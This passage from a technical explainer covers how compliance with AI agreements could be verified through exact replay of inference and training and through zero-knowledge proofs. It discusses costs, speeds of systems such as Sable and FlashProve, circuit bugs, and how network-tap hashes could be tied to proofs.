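A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares numbers from inside the model. The prover saves a short summary of them while it writes the answer. Two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit version. However, this method doesn't check how the prover chose the tokens, so a dishonest prover could write any text, run the declared model over it to get the right summary, and pass.

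Both methods leave the prover some freedom, which it could use to hide information in its answers. Inexact reruns also make it risky to delete traffic and regenerate it later, because one wrong token changes the hash. If each token had an independent 2% chance of differing, a regenerated answer of 1,000 tokens would match the original with probability 0.98^1000, or about one in 600 million. The prover must either store its answers or make the computation exactly repeatable.

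### Repeating inference exactly

Exact repetition turns out to require little extra information. Cankaya used unmodified inference software on Nvidia chips and obtained identical bits in every rerun, apart from the unpredictable kernels mentioned above, as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- the way the model is divided among chips
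- the software versions and kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and it can be recorded as one whole number per pass. Two A100 cards from different cloud providers gave identical results. The content of the other requests in a batch did not affect the results.

The verifier can also use a different type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chips. In one test on a model with 4 billion weights, it correctly predicted all of about 71 million intermediate values. Three clusters with different hardware could therefore reach the same answer. The program does not yet cover chips from other makers, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most leading models do. Reruns of such models on identical chips did match.

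Imitating a chip in software is slow, but a random sample of requests may be small enough to check this way. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors, or at least ten times as many after allowing for the slowdown from imitating the chip. For 32,000 requests a day of 100,000 tokens each, the same arithmetic gives about 4,600 processors. For long requests, a verifier would probably prefer to use real AI chips as the executor.

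Exact results can also show how the prover did the work, because secretly adding a request to a batch may change the rounding errors in the declared answers. The check can miss this, since batches of four and five requests sometimes gave identical results. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt.

The prover can instead use kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Cankaya reports that the version from Thinking Machines Lab reduces throughput by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* gives an overhead of about 34% for a later version in SGLang, a program for running language models. It also describes LLM-42, which enforces exact results only for the requests that need them, so the overhead depends on their share of the traffic. DeepSeek reported in April 2026 that its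 V4 models use such kernels with very little loss of speed. With these kernels, the prover no longer needs to record the batch size, but an undeclared request in the batch also leaves no trace in the other answers.

These kernels don't remove the differences between chips. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service with exactly repeatable answers. Its results matched in every test on two machines with H100 chips, even when the batch size varied by 20%, but none matched between an A100 and an H100. A verifier without the right chips would need software that imitates them.

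### Repeating training steps

Training is harder to repeat because it includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and because the chips constantly add up one another's results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured what it costs to fix the order of all these additions. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips, using texts of different lengths:

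| Tokens per text | Normal time per step | Time with fixed order | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time goes into the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. For a $100 million training run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an added cost of $1.6 million to $8.2 million. This estimate assumes that the percentages also hold for a much larger model on thousands of chips.

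The measurement leaves out tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each layer across the chips in a server. The chips must add up their results at every layer. Nvidia's fast method for this isn't exactly repeatable for messages above 128 megabytes, and the repeatable settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better of these settings could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, although some of the delay may overlap with other work. They propose a custom kernel to avoid the loss but haven't built it.

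Other projects report larger slowdowns. *ReplayAudit* reports that in tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 training steps were identical to the last bit when repeated, and that its method made each step 9% to 11% slower. *DASH* (2026) reports that exact repeatability can reduce training throughput by up to 37.9%, and presents a schedule that speeds up the repeatable backward pass of attention by up to 1.28 times. Even the faster version of the kernels in *OPEN-1B* (2026), a project to make an entire training run auditable, was five to seven times slower than standard software.

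Even when every step is repeatable, the prover may have to redo a lot of work to answer the challenges. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, and the verifier draws 1,000 steps at random. About ten of the drawn steps will fall between each pair of checkpoints. To recover the weights for the last one, the prover has to recompute about 90% of the interval on average, and so about 90% of the whole run. The prover can avoid this by saving checkpoints more often, or by keeping all the weights until each draw if the run is audited in short windows.

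The auditing environment would need to rerun only the 1,000 drawn steps, or 1% of the training. But if the original run used 16,384 chips and each party's cluster has 200, rerunning them would still take about 80% as long as the full training did. Replay is therefore much easier for a service that answers requests, where a single challenge covers only a few seconds or minutes of work on a few chips.

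### The need to handle readable data

During a replay, the verifier's computers process the prover's weights, training data and customer messages in readable form. Cankaya therefore demands stricter protection against leaks for the auditing environment than for the data centre, since even a few leaked bits could matter. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover would do all the work on its own machines, and the verifier's devices would not need access to the weights, training data or messages.

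The environment might fit into three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. But every monitored data centre would need its own, and each one would add a place where secrets could leak. Several data centres could share a facility, but the prover would then have to send its secret data out of the building, at least in encrypted form. Cankaya's draft leaves open which arrangement states would accept, and how to install and power the verifier's computers without creating a hidden connection to the outside. The parties would also have to agree on what to do with those computers after an audit, because their memory may still contain the prover's weights.

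## Zero-knowledge proofs of a computation

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier would no longer need its own computers in the building. The prover repeats the challenged computation and produces a file that shows the recorded result is right, without revealing the secret data. Checking the file takes seconds to a minute, but producing it takes far more computing than the original computation did.

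### What the prover has to show

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement to be proved as

C(x, w) = y

where C is a fixed computation, x is the public input, y is the public output, and w is the witness, the data that the prover keeps secret. The prover claims to know a w that makes the equation true. For a challenged answer from the data centre, x could consist of three hashes: of the approved model's weights, of the request and of the answer. The witness would contain the weights, the request and the answer themselves. C would hash them, run the model, and output 1 if the hashes match and the model gives that answer.

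Cryptographers ask for four properties:

- **Completeness:** a prover that knows a valid w and follows the protocol convinces the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if no valid w exists, a cheating prover convinces the verifier only with a tiny probability, the soundness error.
- **Knowledge soundness:** a prover that convinces the verifier must know a valid w.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

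Ordinary soundness is too weak when x contains hashes. There are 2^256 SHA-256 hashes and far more possible files, so many files share any given hash. One of those files is almost certainly a set of weights that gives whatever answer the operator wants. Nobody could find those weights, but the statement that they exist is true, and soundness rules out only proofs of false statements.

Knowledge soundness closes this gap. It requires an extractor, an efficient algorithm that may run the prover's program many times with different challenges and computes w from the replies. If an extractor can recover a valid w from every program that convinces the verifier, any such program must contain w in some form.

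The definition of zero knowledge uses a second imaginary algorithm, the simulator. It isn't given w, but it produces transcripts that nobody can feasibly distinguish from those of a real proof. The verifier could have run the simulator itself, so a real proof gives it no new information about w. Zero knowledge protects only the witness, so the verifier still sees x and y, and usually C, which could reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore put the description of the architecture into the witness, and expect outsiders to learn only the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

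### Why practical proofs are arguments

Strictly speaking, a proof must be sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The systems discussed here are arguments, which are sound only against a prover with a feasible amount of computing power. One reason is that they depend on commitments, and a prover that could find hash collisions could change its committed data after seeing the verifier's questions.

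The Fiat–Shamir heuristic also makes the proof's security depend on limits to the prover's computing power. In an interactive protocol, the verifier sends random challenges and the prover answers them. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover instead computes each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, which produces a single file that anyone can check later. But the prover can now secretly vary its messages until the hash gives a challenge it can answer even though its claim is false, and with unlimited attempts it would succeed.

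A small soundness error makes this impractical. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for language models with an error of 2^−103 per round. The mining chip from the earlier calculation computes about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If each hash were a separate attempt, the chip would have about a one in 20 billion chance of finding a false proof that passes.

### From a program to equations

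To prove a computation, the prover first expresses it as equations over a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and results wrap around at p. If p is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1. Addition and multiplication are exact, and every number except 0 has an inverse, so the usual rules of algebra apply.

A language model consists largely of sums of products. For two weights w1 and w2 and two inputs a1 and a2, the prover lists every intermediate value and shows that

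u = w1 × a1

v = w2 × a2

s = u + v

Each line is a constraint, so the witness contains u, v and s as well as the weights and inputs. For a model with 32 billion weights run on 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 6 × 10^11 witness values to commit to.

Some operations are awkward to write as sums and products. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, for example, which requires a comparison, and comparing numbers has no direct meaning in a finite field. In a lookup argument, the prover and verifier instead fix a table of allowed input-output pairs, such as (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table. For a division of a by b, the prover can show that the quotient q and remainder r satisfy a = q × b + r, and use a lookup to confirm that r is smaller than b.

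The prover then commits to the witness. In many recent systems, it encodes the witness with an error-correcting code and builds a Merkle tree over the result. Two different witnesses differ in many places once encoded, so a few random openings are likely to expose a false one.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why generating these proofs is slow. AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas the field elements used in the proofs have between 31 and about 256 bits. The prover also has to commit to the intermediate values, which take up much more space than the model. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, a prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The work fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover processed one layer at a time.

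### Freivalds' check

Proof systems save work because checking a result can be much easier than computing it. Freivalds' check does this for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

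Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The two results are equal. If the prover had changed the 50 in C to 51, the second entry of Cr would be 43 + 102 = 145 and the check would fail.

The false matrix would pass only if the second entry of r were 0. More generally, if the verifier picks the entries of r at random from a field with p elements, an incorrect C passes with probability at most 1/p. Solberg's field has about 2.1 billion elements, so checking with two independent vectors reduces this probability to less than one in 10^18. The prover must not know r before it has fixed C, or it could choose an incorrect C that passes.

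With such small matrices, the check saves no work. For two square matrices with 16,384 rows, direct multiplication takes about 4.4 × 10^12 multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 8 × 10^8 multiplications, roughly 5,500 times fewer.

Freivalds' verifier can read all three matrices. When they are secret, many systems use a related method called sumcheck, which needs only a few values from behind the commitments. The entry 50 in C is the sum 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. The prover and verifier draw a straight line through each pair of factors:

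a(t) = 3 + t, which gives 3 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 1

b(t) = 6 + 2t, which gives 6 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1

The prover sends the product of the two lines, s(t) = 18 + 12t + 2t². The verifier confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 18 + 32 = 50, then picks a random t, say 5, and computes s(5) = 128. The prover opens its commitments to show that a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 16, and 8 × 16 = 128.

A prover that claimed 51 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, so a check at a random t from a large field will almost certainly detect the false claim. A sum of 2^n products takes n such rounds, each halving the number of remaining terms. This version still reveals a few values, which a zero-knowledge system must mask with random numbers.

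### Rounding on real chips

Freivalds' check fails on the numbers that AI chips normally produce. A chip rounds as it adds, and A(Br) and Cr combine the same numbers in different orders, so they can differ slightly even if C is exactly what the chip computed. The check would then reject an honest prover. Standard sumcheck has the same problem.

One solution, used by Solberg, is to replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step, so that each input has exactly one correct output. This changes the model's behaviour slightly. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version and the original agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. On two common benchmarks, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen3 models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

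An agreement that allows only approved models would have to account for this. If inspectors ran the safety tests on the original model, a proof about the whole-number version would cover a model they hadn't tested. They could avoid the problem by testing the whole-number version, provided the operator serves that version to customers.

Accepting small differences would let the operator keep its usual arithmetic, and cryptographers have begun to develop a version of sumcheck that tolerates them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list two unsolved problems: finding commitments that remain sound under approximation, and setting a limit that separates rounding from tampering. They also considered converting the chip's numbers into very large whole numbers, but each operation would then take about 121 times as much computation in the finite field they use, and the prover would still have to show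 separately that the chip had rounded correctly.

A third approach describes the rounding itself in equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and estimate that one multiplication and addition then takes about 90 constraints. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also works with the number formats that commercial services use, and doesn't change how the model runs. One of its proofs for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of chip time. There is still no full argument that the faster version hides all secrets.

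### Proving speeds from 2024 to late 2026

Early systems could handle only small models. ZKML, published in 2024, took about an hour to prove one run of an 81-million-weight version of GPT-2. As of November 2026, the best systems prove work by models hundreds or thousands of times larger in seconds or minutes. Two of them are Solberg's Sable and FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A third system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), checks the results of training.

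| System | Date | What one proof covers | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 2024 | One run of the model | 81 million | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | 2024 | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s |
| zkLLMPoT | October 2026 | Most of one pass over 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | A window of 1,024 tokens | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | About 9 s |
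| Sable | November 2026 | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 s |

All the times except ZKML's are for a single AI chip, but the chips and security levels differ. FlashProve's time is an average over batches of 24 windows. Per token and per billion weights used, zkLLM took about 0.03 seconds, Sable 0.0007 and FlashProve 0.0005. The time fell by a factor of around 40 to 60 in two years, partly because the chips were faster.

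Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve's prover first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time per token as running the same model with ordinary software, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load the team tested.

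Sable's overhead is similar, at 41 to 50 times the computation in Solberg's own software. At public rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

Unlike FlashProve's proofs, Sable's are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak secret weights, so a verifier that received 3,000 a day would have enough within a week. Sable could still be useful inside an auditing environment, where the verifier's simple device has to check the work of a fast, untrusted chip. By checking a proof, the device could confirm the chip's result without repeating the computation, but the proofs would have to stay inside the facility to keep the weights secret.

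The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the model's most probable next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but less strictly. Neither setting checks the random choice of tokens that most services use, or detects that an answer has been cut short. A Sable proof covers every token of the answer, the random choices, and the point where the answer ends.

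Speeds may soon improve further. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for a system called Attestable, with a 31-billion-weight model on one chip. That is about 20% faster than Sable's rate for a model of similar size.

### How many answers the operator could prove

The operator of the 200,000-chip data centre could not feasibly prove every answer. With an overhead of 72 to 94 times, doing so would require 14 to 19 million additional chips, roughly the world's entire stock.

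A hundred proving chips would be easier to provide. If each ran at FlashProve's 110 tokens per second, together they could prove about 950 million tokens a day, or 928,000 windows of 1,024 tokens. The data centre produces that many tokens in about 2.4 seconds.

That is more than enough for a random sample. One chip could prove the 3,000 records in the earlier sampling example in less than eight hours if each record has 1,024 tokens. For longer conversations of 16,384 tokens, about 14 chips could prove 3,000 each day at Sable's speed. Chip time is therefore no longer the main obstacle for inference. The operator would still have to serve the whole-number model to all its customers, because the verifier could challenge any answer.

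### Proofs about training

Training is harder to prove because each step adds a backward pass and a weight update to the forward pass. VeriLoRA proves all three parts, but only for low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. A proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A newer system, VFT, needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips and can combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate.

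In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor picks some inputs, and the trainer proves that the finished model reaches the claimed score on them. The proof skips the training steps, so proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. Proving time also grows more slowly than the model. With 104 times as many weights, the proof took only 8.3 times as long. But because the proof doesn't cover how the trainer arrived at the weights, a model trained on forbidden data or with too much computation could still pass.

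Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would add a roughly 5 × 10^5-fold overhead to training a leading model from scratch. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' own design from June 2026 would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Both figures are estimates, and they cover different amounts of the computation. The existing methods prove every operation, while the new design proves a sample of the numbers in a sample of the steps.

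### A virtual machine that checks samples

The new design uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a proof system whose equations describe the instructions of a simple processor. It can prove that any program written for that processor ran correctly, so nobody has to write a new set of equations for each model. But it is slow, because imitating a single floating-point multiplication and addition takes about 1,000 processor cycles. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore add eight specialised sets of equations for common operations, including the one with about 90 constraints.

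When the verifier challenges a training step, the trainer loads the stored weights and repeats the step on ordinary AI chips. The trainer gives the intermediate results to the virtual machine, which checks that they match the hashes from the original run and then recomputes some of them. The trainer's rerun is outside the proof and adds no constraints.

For one matrix product in Llama 3.1, random sampling cuts the proof from about 5 × 10^13 constraints to about 7 × 10^9. The result contains about 34 million numbers, each the sum of 16,384 products. The verifier picks 4,605 of these numbers at random, and only those are proved. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is 10^−20.

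If only one number is wrong, the sample has a 0.014% chance of including it, whereas Freivalds' check would detect it almost every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet determined how small a change could still be useful to a cheater. Their design also checks only 500 numbers from each attention result, because recomputing these takes more computation. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the check misses the error about 0.7% of the time.

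Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full training step of Llama 3.1, including the backward pass, would take 2.6 × 10^13 constraints with sampling. If each chip can prove a million constraints per second, 1,024 chips would take about seven hours. Without sampling, the same chips would need around 170 years. The researchers caution that the assumed speed may be optimistic, and that a multiplication and addition could take from 50 to 150 constraints instead of 90. That range alone would change the seven-hour estimate to between four and 12 hours.

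At $2 per chip-hour, proving one step would cost about $14,000. An average step in a $100 million run of 100,000 steps costs $1,000, so proving all the steps would cost 14 times as much as the training, even with sampling inside each step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a cheaper mixture:

| Type of challenge | Number in the run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $120,000 |
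| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about 0.33% of the training budget. These checks are much weaker than checking 1,000 full steps, which would cost $14 million. If 1% of the steps are corrupted, the ten full-step proofs have only about a 10% chance of including one of them. The 10,000 small checks are almost certain to include an altered operation if each corrupted step alters a tenth of its operations, but their chance is only about 5% if each alters one operation in 2,000.

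Nobody has yet demonstrated the central part of the design, a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the backward pass) for a language model in the chip's native arithmetic. Systems that first convert the numbers to a different form have proved backpropagation. One such system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes per training step in 2024 for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose starting with a language model of at least a million weights and requiring the proved weight adjustments to match the chip's bit for bit. They consider this the riskiest part of their plan because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

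The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token. If companies trained entirely in 8-bit integers, rounding would no longer be a problem and Freivalds' check would work directly, but no leading model was trained this way when Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published their design.

### Errors in circuits, parameters and code

The guarantees above apply only if the equations describe the intended computation. If an equation is missing, a prover can supply a false value and still satisfy the rest. Running an honest prover does not reveal the omission, because correct values satisfy the remaining equations too.

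Wrap-around is a common source of such errors. In the field with seven elements, 3 × 5 = 1, so a prover could claim 1 as the product unless another constraint keeps the numbers small. Solberg's field has about 2^31 elements, and the sums inside a language model can reach 2^30, so the designer has to prove a limit for every step.

Lookup arguments have a similar weakness, because the most common type counts how often each table entry is used, and that count wraps around too. A forbidden value that appears exactly p times, where p is the size of the field, is counted as appearing zero times. This was harmless when proofs contained few lookups, but running a model with 32 billion weights on 16,384 tokens takes about 7 × 10^11 lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg splits the lookups into groups too small for the count to wrap around.

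Missing constraints have also been found in widely used software. In 2025, the developers of RISC Zero, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use as their reference virtual machine, added a missing constraint whose absence had let a malicious prover confuse the two inputs of certain instructions. The same year, the operators of the Solana blockchain repaired a confidential payment system that had left some values out of the Fiat–Shamir hash, which would have let an attacker forge proofs.

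Sometimes the flaw is in the proof method itself. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) that a prover who can choose the program to be proved can defeat one well-known use of Fiat–Shamir. Their program contains the hash function that generates the challenges, so it can predict them. An ordinary language model doesn't compute that hash function, but the attack is a reason not to let the prover write the program without restrictions.

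The security level depends on parameters such as the size of the field and the number of random openings. Some systems based on error-correcting codes have used parameters that rely on unproven conjectures, and cryptographers disproved the strongest of these conjectures in late 2025. Solberg's figure of 2^−103 relies only on proven limits, which require more openings and therefore larger proofs, but it still depends on the random oracle model.

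Computer-checked proofs can rule out many of these errors. The FlashProve team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test. As Pogorelec reports, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system. People have to compare the three by hand.

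*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) narrows this gap by translating working cryptographic code into Lean, where AI systems prove that it meets its specification. For the party that checks proofs, the verifier's code matters most, because a faulty prover program can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. A faulty prover program can still leak secrets, because it produces the random numbers that hide them.

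If somebody finds a flaw in the proof system after an audit, proofs made with the flawed version lose their value. The verifier can then ask for new proofs, but the prover can produce them only if it still has the data behind the old hashes.

### Which machine, when, and what else

A valid proof shows that the prover knows data for which the computation gives the stated result. The equation C(x, w) = y doesn't specify which chip ran the computation or when. The operator could have produced the proof in another country or on rented machines, and could have first run the computation after receiving the challenge.

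An operator could therefore serve a forbidden model to its customers while secretly running the approved model on the same requests, discarding its answers, and presenting valid proofs for them. To rule this out, x must include a hash that an independent monitor made of the real answer in transit. The same applies to proofs about training.

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip, but it is equally valid wherever the prover made it, so it can't tie the computation to a particular building. Although attestation comes from a particular chip, the verifier has to trust that chip's designer and manufacturer, as *AViD Workshop 2026* points out.

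A zero-knowledge proof covers only the computation described in its statement, so an operator could prove that it computed every declared answer correctly while using other chips to train a forbidden model.

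## Making a monitor's output usable in a later proof

To tie a proof to a particular data centre, the prover has to include the hash h that a monitor made there. It shows that it knows a hidden record m for which

H(m) = h

and that m follows the rules. The proof therefore has to run the monitor's hash function on exactly the bytes that the monitor hashed.

The monitor's designer therefore decides, perhaps years ahead, whether a later proof is possible and how much computation it will take. Replay depends less on the choice of hash, because an ordinary processor computes any common hash quickly. Cryptographers have studied the general problem of hashing data first and proving statements about it later, for example in *Hash First, Argue Later* (Fiore, Fournet and colleagues, 2016).

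### One value in two records

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues work through an example with a two-layer network on two machines. Machine 1 multiplies its input by its weights, replaces negative values with zero, and sends the results, called activations, to machine 2. Machine 2 applies the second layer, computes the error, and sends back the values that machine 1 needs to adjust its weights. A tap on the cable records a Merkle root for each message. The trainer publishes its own Merkle roots for the tensors (arrays of numbers) that each machine takes in and produces.

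The verifier later picks a training step and some positions, such as row 3, column 10 of machine 1's activations. The proof then does the following:

1. It opens row 3 of the input under the trainer's root for the inputs.
2. It opens column 10 of the weights under the trainer's root for the weights.
3. It multiplies the two and compares the result with the value under the trainer's root for the products.
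4. It replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and compares this with the value under the trainer's root for the activations.
5. It opens the message under the tap's root, at the place where this activation should be, and checks that it finds the same value.

If each row has 1,024 two-byte activations and counting starts at zero, that place is byte (3 × 1,024 + 10) × 2 = 6,164 of the message.

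The first four steps use only roots that the trainer made, so a trainer could pass them with an invented training run while the machines exchanged data for a different one. The fifth step would expose this if it checked enough values. If half of the activations in each run are zero, two unrelated runs agree at about a quarter of the positions by chance. The probability that they agree at all of 100 randomly chosen positions is around 10^−60.

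The verifier has to take the tap's root from its own copy of the tap's record, since a root supplied by the trainer would prove nothing.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 25 million constraints for layers of 1,024 values and 100 positions on each machine. The two matrix products take 18 million of these, and the comparison with the tap's record takes 6 million.

### A hash for the tap and a hash for the proof

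In this example, the tap and the trainer use different hash functions. The tap uses SHA-256, which shifts and combines individual bits. A chip does this very efficiently, but a proof can only use addition and multiplication in its finite field, so SHA-256 takes about 7,500 constraints per 64-byte block. The trainer uses Poseidon, which is built from additions and multiplications in that field and takes about 75 constraints per hash. A Merkle path of 20 hashes takes about 150,000 constraints with SHA-256 and 1,500 with Poseidon.

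On a chip, the ranking is reversed, and SHA-256 is faster than Poseidon. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put Poseidon at less than a gigabyte per second on programmable chips and network cards, whereas the machines in a large training cluster exchange several hundred gigabytes per second. A single SHA-256 circuit handles 5 to 20 gigabits per second, and a device can hold many of them. However, Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card lacks the SHA-256 circuit its predecessor had and hashes only about 10 gigabytes per second in software, which is marginal for a cluster.

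The trainer can use Poseidon because its AI chips are good at arithmetic. For Llama 3.1, they would hash six tensors per layer, or about 35 gigabytes per training step, which would take an estimated 0.5% to 1.5% of training time. Switching these roots to SHA-256 would save less than 1% of training time but make every path in the proof require about 100 times as much computation. Some blockchain systems make the same division, with one hash function for the main Ethereum chain and another that takes less computation inside their proofs.

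Cankaya and colleagues suggest SHA-3 for their gateway because it runs fast on programmable chips. SHA-3 works on individual bits, which is fine for the replay they have in mind but would add computation to any zero-knowledge proofs used later in its place.

### Trees over messages and packets

For a one-gigabyte message, a tree with leaves of 16 to 64 kilobytes reduces the number of constraints needed to open one value from about 10^11 to a few million. At a million constraints per second, one chip would take 2 to 8 seconds instead of more than a day.

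The tree's advantage shrinks when the verifier checks many values in the same message, because the proof recomputes a flat hash only once. For the 4,605 values that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sample from a tensor, a flat hash takes about 13 times as much computation as a tree with 16-kilobyte leaves, but only three or four times as much as a tree with 64-kilobyte leaves.

Even with a tree, linking a value to the tap's record can take more constraints than recomputing it. Recomputing one entry of a Llama 3.1 matrix product takes 16,384 multiplications and additions, or about 1.5 million constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still expect the link to typically take less than 5% of the proof for a full training step, even if the verifier samples every tensor that crosses a cable between machines. If the verifier samples 4,605 values per tensor, 5% of that proof is enough for about 140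 tensors with the smaller leaves and about 40 with the larger ones. In a common arrangement, the machines split up each layer's weights and collect them as needed. A model with 126 layers then sends several hundred tensors per step, so the link could take well over 5% of the proof unless the verifier samples fewer values.

A tree would help at the gateway too. Suppose the gateway hashes 100 packets of 200 bytes together. Rehashing this group with SHA-256 takes about 2.3 million constraints, which is practical. But an answer of 1,000 tokens, sent ten at a time, fills 100 packets, and on a busy cable each may fall into a different group. Proving that the whole answer left the building would then take about 235 million constraints, mostly for hashing other customers' packets. If the gateway built a small tree over each group, the proof would need to hash only four blocks for each packet and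 seven for its path, or about 8 million constraints in total. The verifier would still receive one hash per group, so guessing the contents would be no easier.

### From bytes on the cable to tensors

The fifth step of the two-machine example requires knowing that the chosen activation starts at byte 6,164. In a real cluster, no published rule gives this position. The chips usually exchange data through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, which cuts tensors into pieces. The size and order of the pieces depend on settings such as the buffer size and the algorithm NCCL selects. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the missing mapping between tensors and traffic their central open engineering problem.

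Some of the numbers on a cable don't belong to any tensor that the trainer has committed to. Suppose three machines have computed the adjustments 2, 5 and 4 for the same weight and want the total. In a ring, the first machine sends 2 to the second. The second adds 5 and sends 7 to the third, which adds 4 and gets 11. A tap on the second cable records the 7, which is a partial sum. Because of rounding, the proof has to add the numbers in the same order as the machines did, so the trainer's private specification has to list that order for every such exchange.

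The tap also has to leave out the packet headers, which operators rarely store for long, as Cankaya points out. It must therefore be able to tell where each packet's payload begins. The boundaries between the tree's leaves also matter, because a two-byte number split across two leaves needs two openings.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see three possible solutions. Somebody could maintain a modified version of NCCL with a fixed, documented format, or Nvidia could add a mode with such a format. A small signed program between NCCL and the network card could also give the tap a copy of each message in a standard format. They expect all three to give the same guarantees, but the signed program looks weaker. It runs on the trainer's machine, so a trainer that managed to alter it could give the tap one message and send another. Detecting this would mean comparing the copy with the actual traffic,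 which requires the missing mapping.

The trainer's software also assigns data to connections. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the tap publish its own list of connections, and that the verifier reject the run if the two lists differ. Cankaya would have the prover label each transfer with the job, the kind of tensor, the layer and the training step. These labels take up little space, and with them the tap doesn't have to work out what it has recorded. Because the prover writes the labels, the verifier can use them only to locate the data, and the proof still has to confirm that the data fit.

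In models that use only some of their weights for each token, the data determine which machine receives which numbers. This mapping changes with every batch, so the trainer must also commit to the routing decisions.

If the tap hashes encrypted traffic, the proof has to include the decryption, and the prover must not be able to choose the key afterwards. With AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, a sender can construct one ciphertext that decrypts to two valid messages under two keys. The tap's hash would fix the ciphertext, but the prover could still choose which message to use in the proof. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the parties generate the keys by a joint coin flip, to stop the prover from hiding information in them. If the parties also record which key belongs to which connection, the prover could no longer choose between messages.

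### What a signature on the hash has to cover

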